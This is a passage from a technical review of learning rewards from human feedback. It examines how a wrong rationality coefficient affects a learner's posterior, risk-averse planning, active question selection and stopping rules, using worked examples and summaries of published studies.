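| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small because the learner usually still picks a good candidate. But on the least favourable decisions, the same mistakes in the weights can cause large losses.

### Modelling the bias itself

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan compare learners that know a simulated person's bias with learners that assume the Boltzmann model with β̂ = 10. Their main tests use small random environments with ten situations, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. They score each learner by its log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives the true reward. Unlike regret, log loss penalises a learner for being confident in the wrong reward.

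With no feedback, the log loss is log 64, or about 4.16. Learners that assumed the Boltzmann model could do worse than this, in which case they would have been better off ignoring the person's behaviour.

The high coefficient may have caused part of this failure. A learner with β̂ = 0 never changes its prior, so its log loss would have been exactly 4.16. A low β̂ can therefore reduce the error caused by a wrong model, but it cannot give the learner the information that a correct model would.

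Irrational behaviour can provide considerable information about the reward. *Human irrationality* simulates a driver who wants to merge into traffic and has one of four possible reward functions. A driver who plans seven steps ahead behaves in much the same way under all four, so their driving provides only about 0.006 of the 2 bits needed to identify the reward. A driver who plans three steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if they care enough about speed, and otherwise merges normally. If the learner knows how far ahead this driver plans, the driver's behaviour provides about 1 bit.

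Designers will rarely know a bias this precisely, but an approximate model may be enough. In many of the simulations, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did better than one that assumed the Boltzmann model. The same was true when the learner confused two forms of myopia, treating a person who plans only a few steps ahead as one who discounts later rewards too steeply, or the reverse. The Boltzmann learner always used β̂ = 10, so these results don't show how an approximate bias model would compare with a carefully fitted coefficient.

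## Dispute over the cost to a planner that acts on its uncertainty

In the two-reward example, every positive β̂ favours the same reward, so whether a wrong value does harm depends on how the planner, the part of the system that chooses actions, uses the learner's belief. A planner that weighs a possible gain against a possible loss needs an accurate probability for each reward, as well as knowing which is more probable.

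### A risky action and a safe one

Suppose a risky action pays 1 if the favoured reward is right and loses 10 if the other one is. A safe action pays 0 either way. If p is the planner's belief in the favoured reward, the risky action has an expected reward of

p - 10 × (1 - p) = 11p - 10

The planner should take it only if p is above 10/11 (about 90.9%), which means odds of more than 10 to 1. After a lead of k, the odds are exp(β̂ × k) to 1, so the lead must be greater than log(10)/β̂, or about 2.3/β̂.

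Suppose the person's true rationality coefficient is β\* = 1. After one answer, a planner that assumes β̂ = 5 assigns 99.3% probability to the favoured reward. It expects the risky action to earn 0.93, so it takes that action. The favoured reward is actually right only 73.1% of the time, so the action loses 1.96 on average. A planner that assumes β̂ = 1 waits until one reward leads by 3 answers, which takes about 6 answers on average. With β̂ = 0.2, the planner waits for a lead of 12, which takes about 26.

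If the planner has to decide after a fixed number of answers, one decision earns these amounts of true reward on average:

| Answers before the decision | β̂ = 5 | β̂ = 1 | β̂ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -1.96 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | -0.37 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

With one or five answers, the overestimate does more damage than the underestimate. With 10, 20 or 40, most leads are large enough to justify acting anyway, so the overestimate does little damage. But with the underestimate, the planner still gives up reward that the evidence has made nearly safe.

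A planner that follows only the most probable reward makes the same decisions for every positive β̂, so using a default value doesn't make those decisions worse. But it treats that reward as certain, so it takes the risky action after one answer and loses 1.96 on average.

### How the price of a low coefficient depends on the stakes

Ghosal and colleagues advise designers to err on the low side. How good this advice is for the planner depends on the size of the possible loss. If the risky action still pays 1 when the favoured reward is right, the planners need these leads before they act:

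| Possible loss | Lead with β̂ = 5 | Lead with β̂ = 1 | Lead with β̂ = 0.2 | Average true reward when the β̂ = 5 planner first acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 12 | -1.96 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 24 | -26.2 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 7 | 35 | -118 |

The planner with β̂ = 0.2 never gives up more than 1 by declining, whereas the damage from β̂ = 5 grows with the possible loss. But when the possible loss is only 2, the planner with β̂ = 5 acts correctly and the one with β̂ = 0.2 misses worthwhile chances.

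A low β̂ can also make a planner reckless. For example, an action might gain 10 if the less probable reward is correct and lose 1 if the more probable reward is correct. A planner with the right coefficient takes this gamble up to a lead of 2. With β̂ = 0.2, it keeps gambling up to a lead of 11, when the chance of winning is about 1 in 60,000. With β̂ = 5, it stops after one answer, although the gamble is then still worth 1.96 on average. A low β̂ therefore makes a planner that maximises expected reward more cautious only when the action would cause a loss under the less probable reward, and leads it to take long-shot bets when the action would bring a large gain under that reward.

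### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

A risk-averse planner gives extra weight to bad outcomes. It computes a policy's return under each candidate reward and uses the posterior to assign a probability to each return. It then applies a risk measure that summarises the low end of the resulting distribution.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, define two such measures. The value at risk at level α is the highest return that the policy reaches or exceeds with a probability of at least α. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst 1 - α of the distribution. For a finite list of rewards, they use a formula that counts only the part of a reward's probability that falls inside this tail:

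CVaR = the largest value, over all numbers t, of t - E[max(0, t - return)] / (1 - α)

E is the average over the posterior. Notation also varies between papers, as Brown and colleagues write 0.95 for the worst 5%, while others write 0.1 for the worst 10%.

Take the risky action with a possible loss of 10, after one answer. A planner with β̂ = 5 gives the other reward a probability of 0.67%, so most of its worst 10% consists of cases in which the favoured reward is right. The average over that tail is

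(0.67 × -10 + 9.33 × 1) / 10 = 0.26

This is above 0, so the planner acts, even though its decision depends only on its worst cases. With β̂ = 1, the other reward has a probability of 26.9% and fills the whole tail, so the CVaR is -10. The value at risk with β̂ = 5 is 1, and it would still be 1 if the possible loss were 10,000, because value at risk doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes beyond the cut-off are. Brown and colleagues give this as one reason to prefer CVaR. Another is that finding the policy with the best value at risk is computationally intractable in general.

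The planners need these leads before they take the risky action:

| What the planner maximises | β̂ = 5 | β̂ = 1 | β̂ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 1 | 5 | 24 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 2 | 6 | 27 |

Risk aversion does not make up for a β̂ of 5. A planner that guards against its worst 5% acts at a lead of 2, even though the action still loses 0.31 on average. To make it wait for a lead of 3, the designers would have to set the tail to about the worst 0.05%, and they could calculate that figure only if they knew β\*. With β̂ = 0.2, a planner that guards against its worst 10% still refuses to act at a lead of 23, even though the chance of a loss is about one in ten billion.

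A planner that prepares for the worst reward still possible avoids the problem, because both rewards remain possible under any finite β̂. But it also never takes the risky action, however many answers it gets. Brown and colleagues criticise such planners as too conservative, citing the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

### Combining average and worst-case reward

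The method of Brown and colleagues lets the designers choose a point between these extremes. It finds the policy that maximises

λ × expected return + (1 - λ) × CVaR

The planner uses only the average at λ = 1 and only the tail at λ = 0. With β̂ = 5 and a 10% tail, both terms are positive for the risky action after one answer, so the planner takes it at every λ.

Their first experiment has no demonstrator, so it has no β. A factory can replace a machine's parts at a high cost or let the machine age, which is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive. The planner with λ = 1 never replaces the parts. The planner with λ = 0, which guards against the worst 1% of outcomes, sometimes replaces them in the middle of the machine's life and always replaces them in the last stage. Policies between these two give up a little expected return for much better returns in the worst cases.

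In the second experiment, the learner is given one demonstration on a grid of red and white cells and draws 2,000 samples from the reward posterior computed with β̂ = 10. The demonstrator stays on white cells, but the demonstration does not show how bad red cells are. A planner that uses only the average takes a short cut through red cells. A planner that compares its return with the demonstrator's and guards against the worst 5% of cases avoids them.

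Brown and colleagues call a coefficient of 10 relatively small, and it allows for occasional mistakes in the demonstrations. With this coefficient, their planner departs from the demonstrated action in one state when it guards against low absolute returns. They report that with a large coefficient, the same planner copies every demonstrated action. This shows that β̂ can change a cautious policy, but not which value gives better results. They also score the policies on samples from the learner's own posterior, so if a wrong β̂ distorted that posterior, it would distort the scores too.

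The width of the posterior matters for another reason in a later version of the method, described in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021). A planner that compares itself with the demonstrator imitates where the reward is uncertain and tries to do better where the posterior is confident. If β̂ is somewhat too high, the planner may stop imitating too early. Very high and very low values can both cause it to imitate. At a very high β̂, the learner takes every demonstrated action to be the best one. Near β̂ = 0, the learner knows too little to tell which changes would be improvements, so a planner that guards only against falling short of the demonstrator copies the demonstrator's mistakes too.

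### Risk-averse planning with an overconfident posterior

Bajgar and colleagues compared planners that maximise the average return with planners that maximise the average of the worst 10%. In 100 random gridworlds, a simulated demonstrator with β\* = 2 gave five short demonstrations, and their method used the same value for β̂. They also ran a slower sampling method, whose posterior served as the reference, and AVRIL, an earlier approximate method. A return of 0 equals that of a random policy, and 100 is the best possible:

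| Method | True return, planning for the average | True return, planning for the worst 10% | Worst 10%, planning for the average | Worst 10%, planning for the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference sampling | 75.4 | 75.8 | 59.9 | 62.1 |
| Bajgar and colleagues' method | 70.8 | 66.9 | 49.0 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | -22.2 | 36.7 | -86.3 | 14.0 |

The last two columns use the reference posterior for every method. With the two accurate posteriors, caution made little difference compared with the standard errors of 1 to 4 points.

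AVRIL's posterior was overconfident: its 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time, compared with about 90% for the other two methods. Risk-averse planning greatly improved AVRIL's return, but it was still about half that of the reference method. This suggests that caution can reduce the harm from an overconfident posterior but not remove it. The evidence about β̂ is indirect, because AVRIL's overconfidence came from its approximation rather than from β̂. AVRIL's average estimates were also wrong, which would hurt a planner even if the posterior had the right width.

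The experiment also shows that a planner that guards against the worst cases would reject the best policy for the true reward even when β̂ is correct. Under the reference posterior, that policy averages -4.1 in its worst 10% of cases because it crosses parts of the grid that the demonstrator never visited, where very negative rewards remain plausible. A β̂ below the true value would create similar doubt about the parts that the demonstrator did visit.

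Bajgar and colleagues tested wrong coefficients, as described earlier, but did not measure the return or its worst cases, so their test does not settle how a wrong β̂ affects a risk-averse planner.

### A cautious planner with a free reward scale

*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) combines risk aversion with preference comparisons. Its choice formula has no rationality coefficient, which amounts to setting β̂ = 1. The method counts each trajectory's wins and losses, and assigns more uncertainty to trajectories that people have rarely compared. The planner then maximises the average of the worst 10% of returns, which reflect bad luck in the environment as well as uncertainty about the reward.

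In one test, a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a target, and random disturbances affect its movements in a zone on the direct route. Xu and colleagues varied the share of bad cases that the planner guards against:

| Share guarded against | Average reward | Average of the worst 10% of episodes | Average steps in the risky zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | -2,084 | -2,420 | 19 |
| 10% | -1,896 | -2,215 | 22 |
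| 20% | -1,993 | -2,539 | 30 |
| 100% (no risk aversion) | -1,768 | -2,635 | 53 |

Guarding against the worst 10% raised reward in the worst episodes by 420 points but lowered average reward by 128 points. Guarding against the worst 5% instead cut the robot's steps in the risky zone from about 125 to 83 in the worst 10% of cases, but it lowered both the average reward and the reward in the worst episodes.

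On four other simulated tasks, the method learned from real people's comparisons. It had the best worst-case reward on all four and the best average on three, and on the fourth its average was about 2 points below the best, which was 553. These tasks impose large random penalties for risky movements, so avoiding risk also helps the average. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models on comparisons that put safety first. GPT-4o preferred the fine-tuned models' answers to the original models' answers 61.1% and 65.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% and 59.3% for standard training.

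Xu and colleagues did not test a wrong β̂, but their design gives some protection against one. The method sets the average trajectory's reward to 0 and leaves the scale free, so changing the coefficient throughout would only rescale the inferred rewards, and CVaR with them. The ranking of policies should stay the same. The planner in the two-reward example lacks this protection because its candidate rewards have fixed sizes.

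One of their experiments comes close to varying β\*. They raised the probability that simulated people prefer the risky route from 60% to 80%. With β̂ = 1, the learner infers that the reward gap rose from 0.41 to 1.39, but the same change in preferences would occur if the gap stayed constant and β\* rose by a factor of 3.4. The difference in average learned reward between the routes grew, while the difference in variance stayed about the same. This is how a free scale should behave, but the experiment measured learned rewards, not the returns of the resulting policies.

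### Widening predictions when a person stops fitting the model

A planner can also estimate β while it acts. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues did this for a small drone that shares a room with a walking person. The drone assumes the person is heading for a known goal by the shortest route. It predicts their next steps with the Boltzmann model, so a higher β gives a narrower prediction.

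Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of how well the model currently explains the person's behavior, rather than as a fixed trait. After each step the person takes, the drone uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of about ten values of β. It also gradually flattens these probabilities so that old observations count for less. If the person walks around a coffee spill that is missing from the drone's model, their steps look irrational, so low values of β become more probable and the predictions widen. When there are several possible goals, the drone can infer the goal and β together. It rejects any point on its path where the predicted chance of a collision is above 1%.

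Sixteen people walked a total of 48 routes, and a simulated drone flew around the recordings. Fisac and colleagues compared estimating β with fixing it at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three methods were about equally safe and fast. When people avoided the spill, the drone that estimated β kept a greater distance than the other two and also arrived sooner. When people walked to a goal unknown to the drone, the distances were similar, but estimating β saved several seconds.

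The low coefficient was therefore no safer than the estimate, and around the spill it let the drone come closer to the person. One possible reason is the 1% limit on collision probability. The room is 3.66 metres wide, and a collision is counted when the drone is inside a 0.3-metre square around the person. If the drone's prediction gave every position in the room equal probability, the chance of a collision at any moment would be 0.67%, before allowing for the drone's own tracking errors, so every path would pass. The drone also checks only the most dangerous moment of a path, which Fisac and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic, and a wide prediction spreads the risk over many moments.

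These results support estimating β, but the study compared estimation with only two fixed values, both extreme, so it does not show that estimation beats a well-chosen constant. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues research on the method.

The same idea works for the risky action with a possible loss of 10 if the learner averages over coefficients of 0.2, 1 and 5, as in the previous section. After three As in a row, its belief in the first reward is 93.3%, so the planner acts, as it would with β̂ = 1. After four As and one B, A also leads by 3, but the contradiction lowers the belief to 82.5%, and the planner waits. Waiting gives up an average gain of 0.48 if β\* = 1 and avoids an average loss of 2.90 if β\* = 0.2.

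## Dispute over choosing questions by expected information gain

A learner that picks its own questions uses β̂ both to predict how much it would learn from each question and to interpret the answer. A wrong value can therefore lead it to ask a poor question and to misread the reply. Ghosal and colleagues' advice to err on the low side came from experiments with randomly chosen questions, and it is less clear that the advice holds when the learner chooses them.

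### How β̂ sets the value of a question

The usual measure of a question's value is its expected information gain:

expected information gain = H(answer) - E[H(answer | reward)]

H is entropy in bits, and E is the average over the learner's reward posterior. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known, and it comes only from the person's unreliability. The difference is the expected drop in the entropy of the reward posterior.

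In the two-reward example, both answers are equally likely beforehand, so the first term is 1 bit. With β̂ = 5, the learner predicts that a person with a known reward would answer correctly 99.3% of the time, so the entropy of the answer given the reward is 0.06 bits. The learner therefore calculates an expected gain of 0.94 bits.

A log score shows what the learner really gains. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true reward, so it rises by 1 when that probability doubles. For a person with β\* = 1, the average results are:

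| β̂ | Gain the learner expects | Average change in log score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.94 | -0.95 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.059 |

With β̂ = 5, the learner gains 0.99 bits from a correct answer but loses 6.22 bits from a mistake, which the person makes 26.9% of the time. The learner cannot detect this loss because its posterior entropy falls by 0.94 bits after either answer, exactly as predicted.

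With β̂ = 0.2, the learner gains more information than it expects, but only about a third of what the answer could provide. It might also skip a useful question because it predicts so little gain.

A wrong prediction of information gain can still lead to the right choice of question. If every candidate reward gives every question a gap of the same size, the best question is the one that splits the candidates most evenly, whatever the value of β̂. The choice depends on β̂ when some questions have larger gaps than others.

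### Easy questions and hard ones

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car learning how fast its passenger would like to merge. At first, every speed from 20 to 30 mph is treated as equally likely. The car could halve that range by asking whether the passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph, but few people could tell the two apart.

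Suppose the reward falls by 1 for every mile per hour away from the passenger's ideal speed. A choice between 20 and 30 mph halves the range at 25 mph, as does a choice between 24.9 and 25.1 mph, but its two options differ much more in reward for most passengers. With β̂ = 1, the expected information gain is 0.76 bits for the first question and 0.007 bits for the second. With β̂ = 100, it is about 1 bit for each, because the learner assumes that the passenger can answer either one.

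Bıyık and colleagues compare expected information gain with volume removal, an older method that selects questions whose answers the learner cannot predict, regardless of why. They prove that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible volume removal score, even though its answer reveals nothing and its expected information gain is zero.

Bıyık and colleagues ran each of four simulated tasks 100 times, and the learner that used expected information gain learned faster and received fewer wrong answers. They also tested both methods on people, with 15 in two simulated tasks and 12 in a task with a real robot arm. Participants rated the questions chosen by information gain as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

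The comparison formula in these experiments has no coefficient, so β̂ was 1, and the simulated people answered by the same formula. The results show that including human error in the calculation helps, but Bıyık and colleagues did not test a wrong β̂. If β̂ is high enough, the second term of the expected information gain is close to zero, and the learner again chooses questions almost entirely by how unpredictable the answers are.

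An overestimate can then make the learner prefer the worse question. Suppose there are four equally likely rewards and two possible questions. In the hard question, two rewards favour each option, always by 0.5. In the easy question, one reward favours the first option and three favour the second, always by 3. The expected information gains are:

| β | Hard question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|
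| 10 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.57 |

A learner with β̂ = 10 asks the hard question because it splits the rewards evenly. If β\* = 1, the person answers that question correctly only 62% of the time, and the easy question would provide about 13 times as much information. The learner chooses the hard question only when β̂ exceeds about 7, so a moderate overestimate would not change its choice in this example.

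### Correcting only one of the two uses

Designers could give the learner one coefficient for choosing the question and another for interpreting the answer. With the same four rewards, the average change in log score would be:

| True coefficient | Question chosen | Answer interpreted with β̂ = 10 | Answer interpreted with β̂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β\* = 1 | Hard (chosen with β̂ = 10) | -1.73 | 0.04 |
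| β\* = 1 | Easy (chosen with β̂ = 1) | -1.20 | 0.57 |
| β\* = 10 | Hard (chosen with β̂ = 10) | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| β\* = 10 | Easy (chosen with β̂ = 1) | 0.81 | 0.74 |

When β\* = 1, a learner that uses β = 10 both to choose the question and to interpret the answer loses 1.73 bits. Correcting only the choice of question still leaves a loss of 1.20 bits, because a wrong answer to the easy question is rare but very damaging when the learner treats the answer as nearly certain. Correcting only the interpretation removes the loss, but the learner then gains almost nothing from the hard question.

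When β\* = 10, a learner that uses β = 1 both to choose questions and to interpret answers gains 0.74 bits, not far below the best possible 0.94. Correcting only the value used to choose questions makes the learner worse off, because it then asks the hard question, gets a reliable answer, and treats that answer as barely better than a guess.

### Choosing between kinds of feedback

The learner may also have to decide whether to ask for a comparison, in which the person chooses between two courses of action, or a demonstration, in which they choose from every possible one. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative when β is low and demonstrations when it is high, even if the person has the same β for both.

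They explain the result with a small artificial example, and a simplified version shows how it works. Suppose a person cares about either the speed or the height of a robot arm, but not both, and wants either more or less of it. That gives four equally likely rewards. In a demonstration, the person picks one of 40 options, each of which changes one feature. Four of the options are extreme, worth 1 or -1 if they change the feature the person cares about. The other 36 are moderate and worth only 0.2 or -0.2. An option that changes the other feature is worth 0. In a comparison, the learner can offer any two of the options. The expected information gains are:

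| β | Best comparison | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

With β = 1, the person picks an extreme option in only about 12% of demonstrations, and a moderate option reveals little about the reward, whereas a comparison can leave the moderate options out. With β = 10, the person almost always demonstrates the best of the 40 options, which identifies the reward nearly perfectly, while a comparison provides at most 1 bit.

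An error in either direction makes the learner ask for the wrong kind of feedback. If it overestimates the person's reliability (β\* = 1, β̂ = 10), it requests a demonstration that provides 0.05 bits when another kind of feedback would have provided 0.24. If it underestimates their reliability (β\* = 10, β̂ = 1), it asks them to compare the two extreme options for a single feature, which gives 0.50 bits, about a quarter of what a demonstration would give.

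### The active experiments

Ghosal and colleagues separately tested the two uses of β̂, choosing requests and interpreting the answers, in their gridworlds. The learner could ask for demonstrations, comparisons or decisions about when to stop the agent, and it picked the request with the highest expected information gain. They tested four versions of the learner, one for each combination of correct or default coefficients in the two uses.

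In the main experiment, the true coefficients were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stopping decisions, and the default was 1 for all three. The default therefore made demonstrations look more reliable than they were and comparisons less reliable. Using the correct coefficients to choose requests was particularly important here because it led the learner to ask for comparisons. Interpreting those answers with the default did relatively little harm, since the default was too low for comparisons.

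An experiment in their appendix reversed the order of reliability. The true coefficients were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stopping decisions, so the default of 10 overestimated all three. Using the correct coefficients to interpret feedback now mattered more. The learner mostly asked for demonstrations even with the default, but the default made it far too confident in them.

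In a third case, the default was again too high for every kind of feedback, but comparisons were the most reliable. The learner then needed the correct coefficients both to ask for comparisons and to avoid trusting the answers too much.

These results fit the earlier advice about interpretation, where overestimates did the most damage. But erring on the low side doesn't help designers judge how reliable one kind of feedback is relative to another. In the main experiment, a default of 0.1 would not have overestimated anyone, but it would have hidden that comparisons were 100 times as reliable as demonstrations by this measure. The experiment also doesn't separate the harm of underestimating comparisons from the harm of overestimating demonstrations, because both errors occurred together.

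This evidence has other limits. Ghosal and colleagues estimated the value of a demonstration from a small number of simulated ones, so some of the learner's choices may reflect sampling error. They also assumed that every request takes the same time and effort, although they acknowledge that requests differ in both. Their study of seven people does not separate the two uses of β̂, because the learner with fitted coefficients used them for both.

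### Whether to start with demonstrations

Ghosal and colleagues present their findings as a reason not to rely on the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues recommend that practice and give a proof in its favour. They argue that collecting demonstrations before choosing comparisons gives at least as much information as collecting them afterwards. The person provides the same demonstrations either way, but a learner that has already seen them can choose better comparisons.

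The two positions are partly compatible. The proof concerns the order in which to use demonstrations that the learner will receive anyway, whereas Ghosal and colleagues ask whether the learner should request a demonstration or something else.

The proof is also sound only for a single comparison, where the learner picks the best one available given what it knows. For a series, the proof depends on the assumption that picking the best next question each time produces a series at least as informative as any other. Bıyık and colleagues say elsewhere that this method has no such guarantee.

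The benefit also depends on an accurate model of the demonstrations. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, starting with one demonstration sped up learning in all three environments. In the robot arm environment, where good demonstrations are harder to give, learning was slower with three initial demonstrations than with one, though still faster than with none. They attribute this to the poorer demonstrations concentrating the learner's beliefs too far from the true reward. A β̂ that is too high for demonstrations would have the same effect, and the learner would then choose its comparisons based on those mistaken beliefs.

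### Choosing whom to ask

If several people can answer, the learner can choose the person as well as the question. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, by Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, shows that a less reliable person is sometimes more informative than the most reliable one, because mistakes reveal the size of the gap in reward between the options.

Suppose the learner already knows that A is better than B and wants to find out whether the gap is 1 or 2. An answer from a person with β = 5, who almost never makes a mistake at either gap, gives only 0.003 bits of information. An answer from a person with β = 1 gives 0.026 bits, about eight times as much. But an answer from an even noisier person, with β = 0.2, gives only 0.002 bits.

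Barnett and colleagues tested this idea in a simulation that recommends restaurants by their cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. The learner could choose among 21 people with coefficients (β) from 0 to 4. For each of 100 randomly chosen comparisons, it picked the person whose answer it expected to reduce its error the most. Over 100 repetitions, this worked better than always asking the most reliable person, always asking someone with β = 1, or asking people at random. The learner tended to ask reliable people first, to find out which options were better, and noisier people later, to find out by how much.

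The learner knew everyone's coefficient exactly. This matters most in the later stage, because a wrong coefficient rescales every gap the learner infers. Noisy people can therefore help measure rewards only if the designers know how noisy those people are. Barnett and colleagues list learning the coefficients together with the reward as future work.

### How chosen questions can bias the result

When feature differences are equally likely to point in every direction, a learner with weights of fixed length finds the right direction for any positive β̂. This may not hold if the learner chooses its own questions.

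Suppose a reward has two features, each with a weight of 0.71, and the learner is restricted to nonnegative weights that form a vector of length 1. It repeatedly asks the person to choose between two options that differ only by one unit of the first feature. With β\* = 1, the person picks the option with more of it 67% of the time. If the learner assumes β̂ = 5, only a weight of 0.14 on the first feature matches that rate, so it estimates the second weight as 0.99. It would then give up seven units of the first feature for slightly more than one unit of the second, although the two are equally valuable. If it assumes β̂ = 0.2, no permitted weight predicts a rate as high as 67%, and the closest fit is a weight of 1 on the first feature and 0 on the second. In both cases, more answers to the same question make the learner more certain of its wrong estimate.

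Other questions would avoid this error. If the learner offers one unit of the first feature against one unit of the second, the true gap is zero, and the person picks each option half the time. The true weights predict this for every value of β̂, so the learner infers the right direction from the answers.

A learner that maximises expected information gain may choose such questions without being designed to. With two features and feature differences of a fixed size, the most informative pairs are eventually those that the learner rates almost equally. If the available pairs include no near ties, a wrong β̂ can bias the estimate again. Near ties can also mislead the learner. If undecided people follow their most important feature, as some of Flanigan and Si's simulated people do, their answers will not split evenly, and the learner will infer that the options differ in value.

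### Active learning under a wrong preference model

Statisticians call the general problem active learning bias. A learner that selects its own data may predict poorly on the cases that matter, because the selected cases are not typical of them. When the model is wrong, the version that best fits the selected cases may fit the rest badly. Selecting unusual cases does little harm if the model is right, since what the learner finds there also holds elsewhere.

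Sloman and colleagues studied this problem in a simulation of choices between gambles. Each question offered a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss, and the alternative was to get nothing. The learner chose from 200 such gambles. It assumed that people weigh each outcome by its probability, with a single unknown number α that bends the value of money:

value = p × gain^α - (1 - p) × loss^α

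In the first test, the simulated people followed this formula. Active learning and random questions eventually led to equally good predictions, but active learning reached them faster.

In the second test, the simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, a more realistic model from psychology. They distorted probabilities and gave losses up to twice as much weight as gains. Someone who gives losses double weight may refuse an even chance of winning $15 or losing $10. The learner's formula gives that gamble a positive value for every α above zero, so no value of α can explain why the person would usually refuse it. Over 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 questions each, the active learner now made worse predictions than the one that asked random questions.

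The formula for turning values into choices contained a sensitivity number that works exactly like β. The learner's sensitivity was correctly set to 1 in both tests, so the bias came from the wrong formula for value, and a correct β̂ did not prevent it. Sloman and colleagues then set the learner's sensitivity to 0.1 and left the simulated people's at 1. Assuming more noise than there was reduced the harm from active learning.

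This supports the case for a low β̂, but it is unclear whether the benefit came from better questions or from more cautious interpretation. Sloman and colleagues separated the two in a simpler problem, where the learner fits a straight line to data from a curve. Assuming ten times as much noise removed the bias. The improvement was almost the same when the learner kept this assumption but used the questions it would have chosen under the original one, so nearly all of the benefit came from interpretation. They did not repeat this check with the gambles, and in the straight-line problem the answers do not affect which questions the learner picks, so the result may not carry over to comparisons.

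In another test, the learner made yes-or-no predictions from a straight line when the true relationship was curved. Bias here meant how much worse the active learner's predictions were than those of a learner given random questions. Assuming more noise again reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. A low β̂ can improve this comparison by making both learners equally vague. With β̂ = 0, the bias would be zero only because neither would learn anything. Sloman and colleagues acknowledge that assuming more noise weakens the conclusions a learner can draw from limited data.

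### A corrected criterion

Instead of changing the assumed noise, designers can change the rule for choosing questions. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, start by dividing a learner's prediction error into parts. One part is the error of the best prediction that the model allows, and another is the distance between that prediction and the learner's own. If these errors are a and b, the total squared error is

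(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

The last term can be positive or negative. For example, suppose the truth is 3 and the best version of the model predicts 5, so a = 2. A learner that predicts 6 has b = 1 and a squared error of 9. One that predicts 4 is equally far from the best version, with b = -1, but its squared error is only 1 because the two errors partly cancel. Tang and colleagues average these terms over the cases the learner will have to predict.

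Expected information gain takes no account of this interaction, or of whether the chosen questions resemble the cases that matter. The criterion of Tang and colleagues therefore multiplies it by two other factors:

score = expected information gain × representativeness × disagreement

The second factor is higher for questions that make the whole set more similar to the cases of interest. To compute the third, the learner trains another model on the same data and pushes that model's predictions to differ from the learner's. The factor is higher where the two models disagree strongly, which Tang and colleagues use as a sign that a question could help offset the model's error.

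They tested the criterion on fitting a line to a curve, locating the sources of a signal, and choosing when to take blood samples after a drug dose. When the model was wrong, the criterion led to more accurate predictions in all three tests than random questions or expected information gain alone. It also did better than a version without the disagreement factor. In the last two tests, it chose the least representative questions of all the methods and still had the lowest error, so representativeness alone cannot explain its success.

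None of these tests involved human preferences, and the criterion would not by itself correct a wrong β̂, because its first factor still depends on the assumed noise. In the example with four rewards, a learner with β̂ = 10 would still overrate the hard question on that factor, and the other two factors might or might not reverse the choice. The disagreement factor uses only the size of the difference between the two models, not its direction, so it does not directly show whether the errors at a given point add up or cancel. The designers must also choose the strength of both corrections, and Tang and colleagues warn that adjusting one property affects the others.

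Sloman and colleagues suggest a simpler precaution, which is to include some exploratory questions alongside the most informative ones. If the designers spread these questions evenly across directions, they can also use them as a check, because the answers should point to the true direction even if β̂ is wrong. In the example with two equal weights, the repeated question leads a learner with β̂ = 5 to a direction 37° from the truth. An estimate from 100 evenly spread comparisons would typically be off by about 14°, so the designers would usually notice a discrepancy that large.

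## Dispute over when to ask for more feedback

A learner that asks questions needs a stopping rule, which determines when it stops asking and acts on what it has learned. Assuming a low β̂ keeps the learner unsure, but whether an unsure learner keeps asking depends on the rule, so a low β̂ is not always the safe choice. It can make a learner ask five times as many questions as it needs under one rule and none at all under another.

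### Stopping at a set level of belief

The simplest rule is to stop asking for feedback once one reward has a probability of at least 95%. In the two-reward example, a lead of k gives odds of exp(β̂ × k) to 1, and 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. The learner therefore stops when β̂ × k reaches log 19, or about 2.94. That takes a lead of 1 when β̂ = 5, 3 when β̂ = 1, and 15 when β̂ = 0.2.

The lead moves up or down by one with each answer, so it is a random walk that ends when either reward is k ahead. Take any series of answers that ends with the right reward k ahead. Swapping every A and B gives a series that ends with the wrong reward k ahead. The first series has k more right answers than wrong ones, which makes it exp(β\* × k) times as probable as the second. This holds for every such pair of series, so

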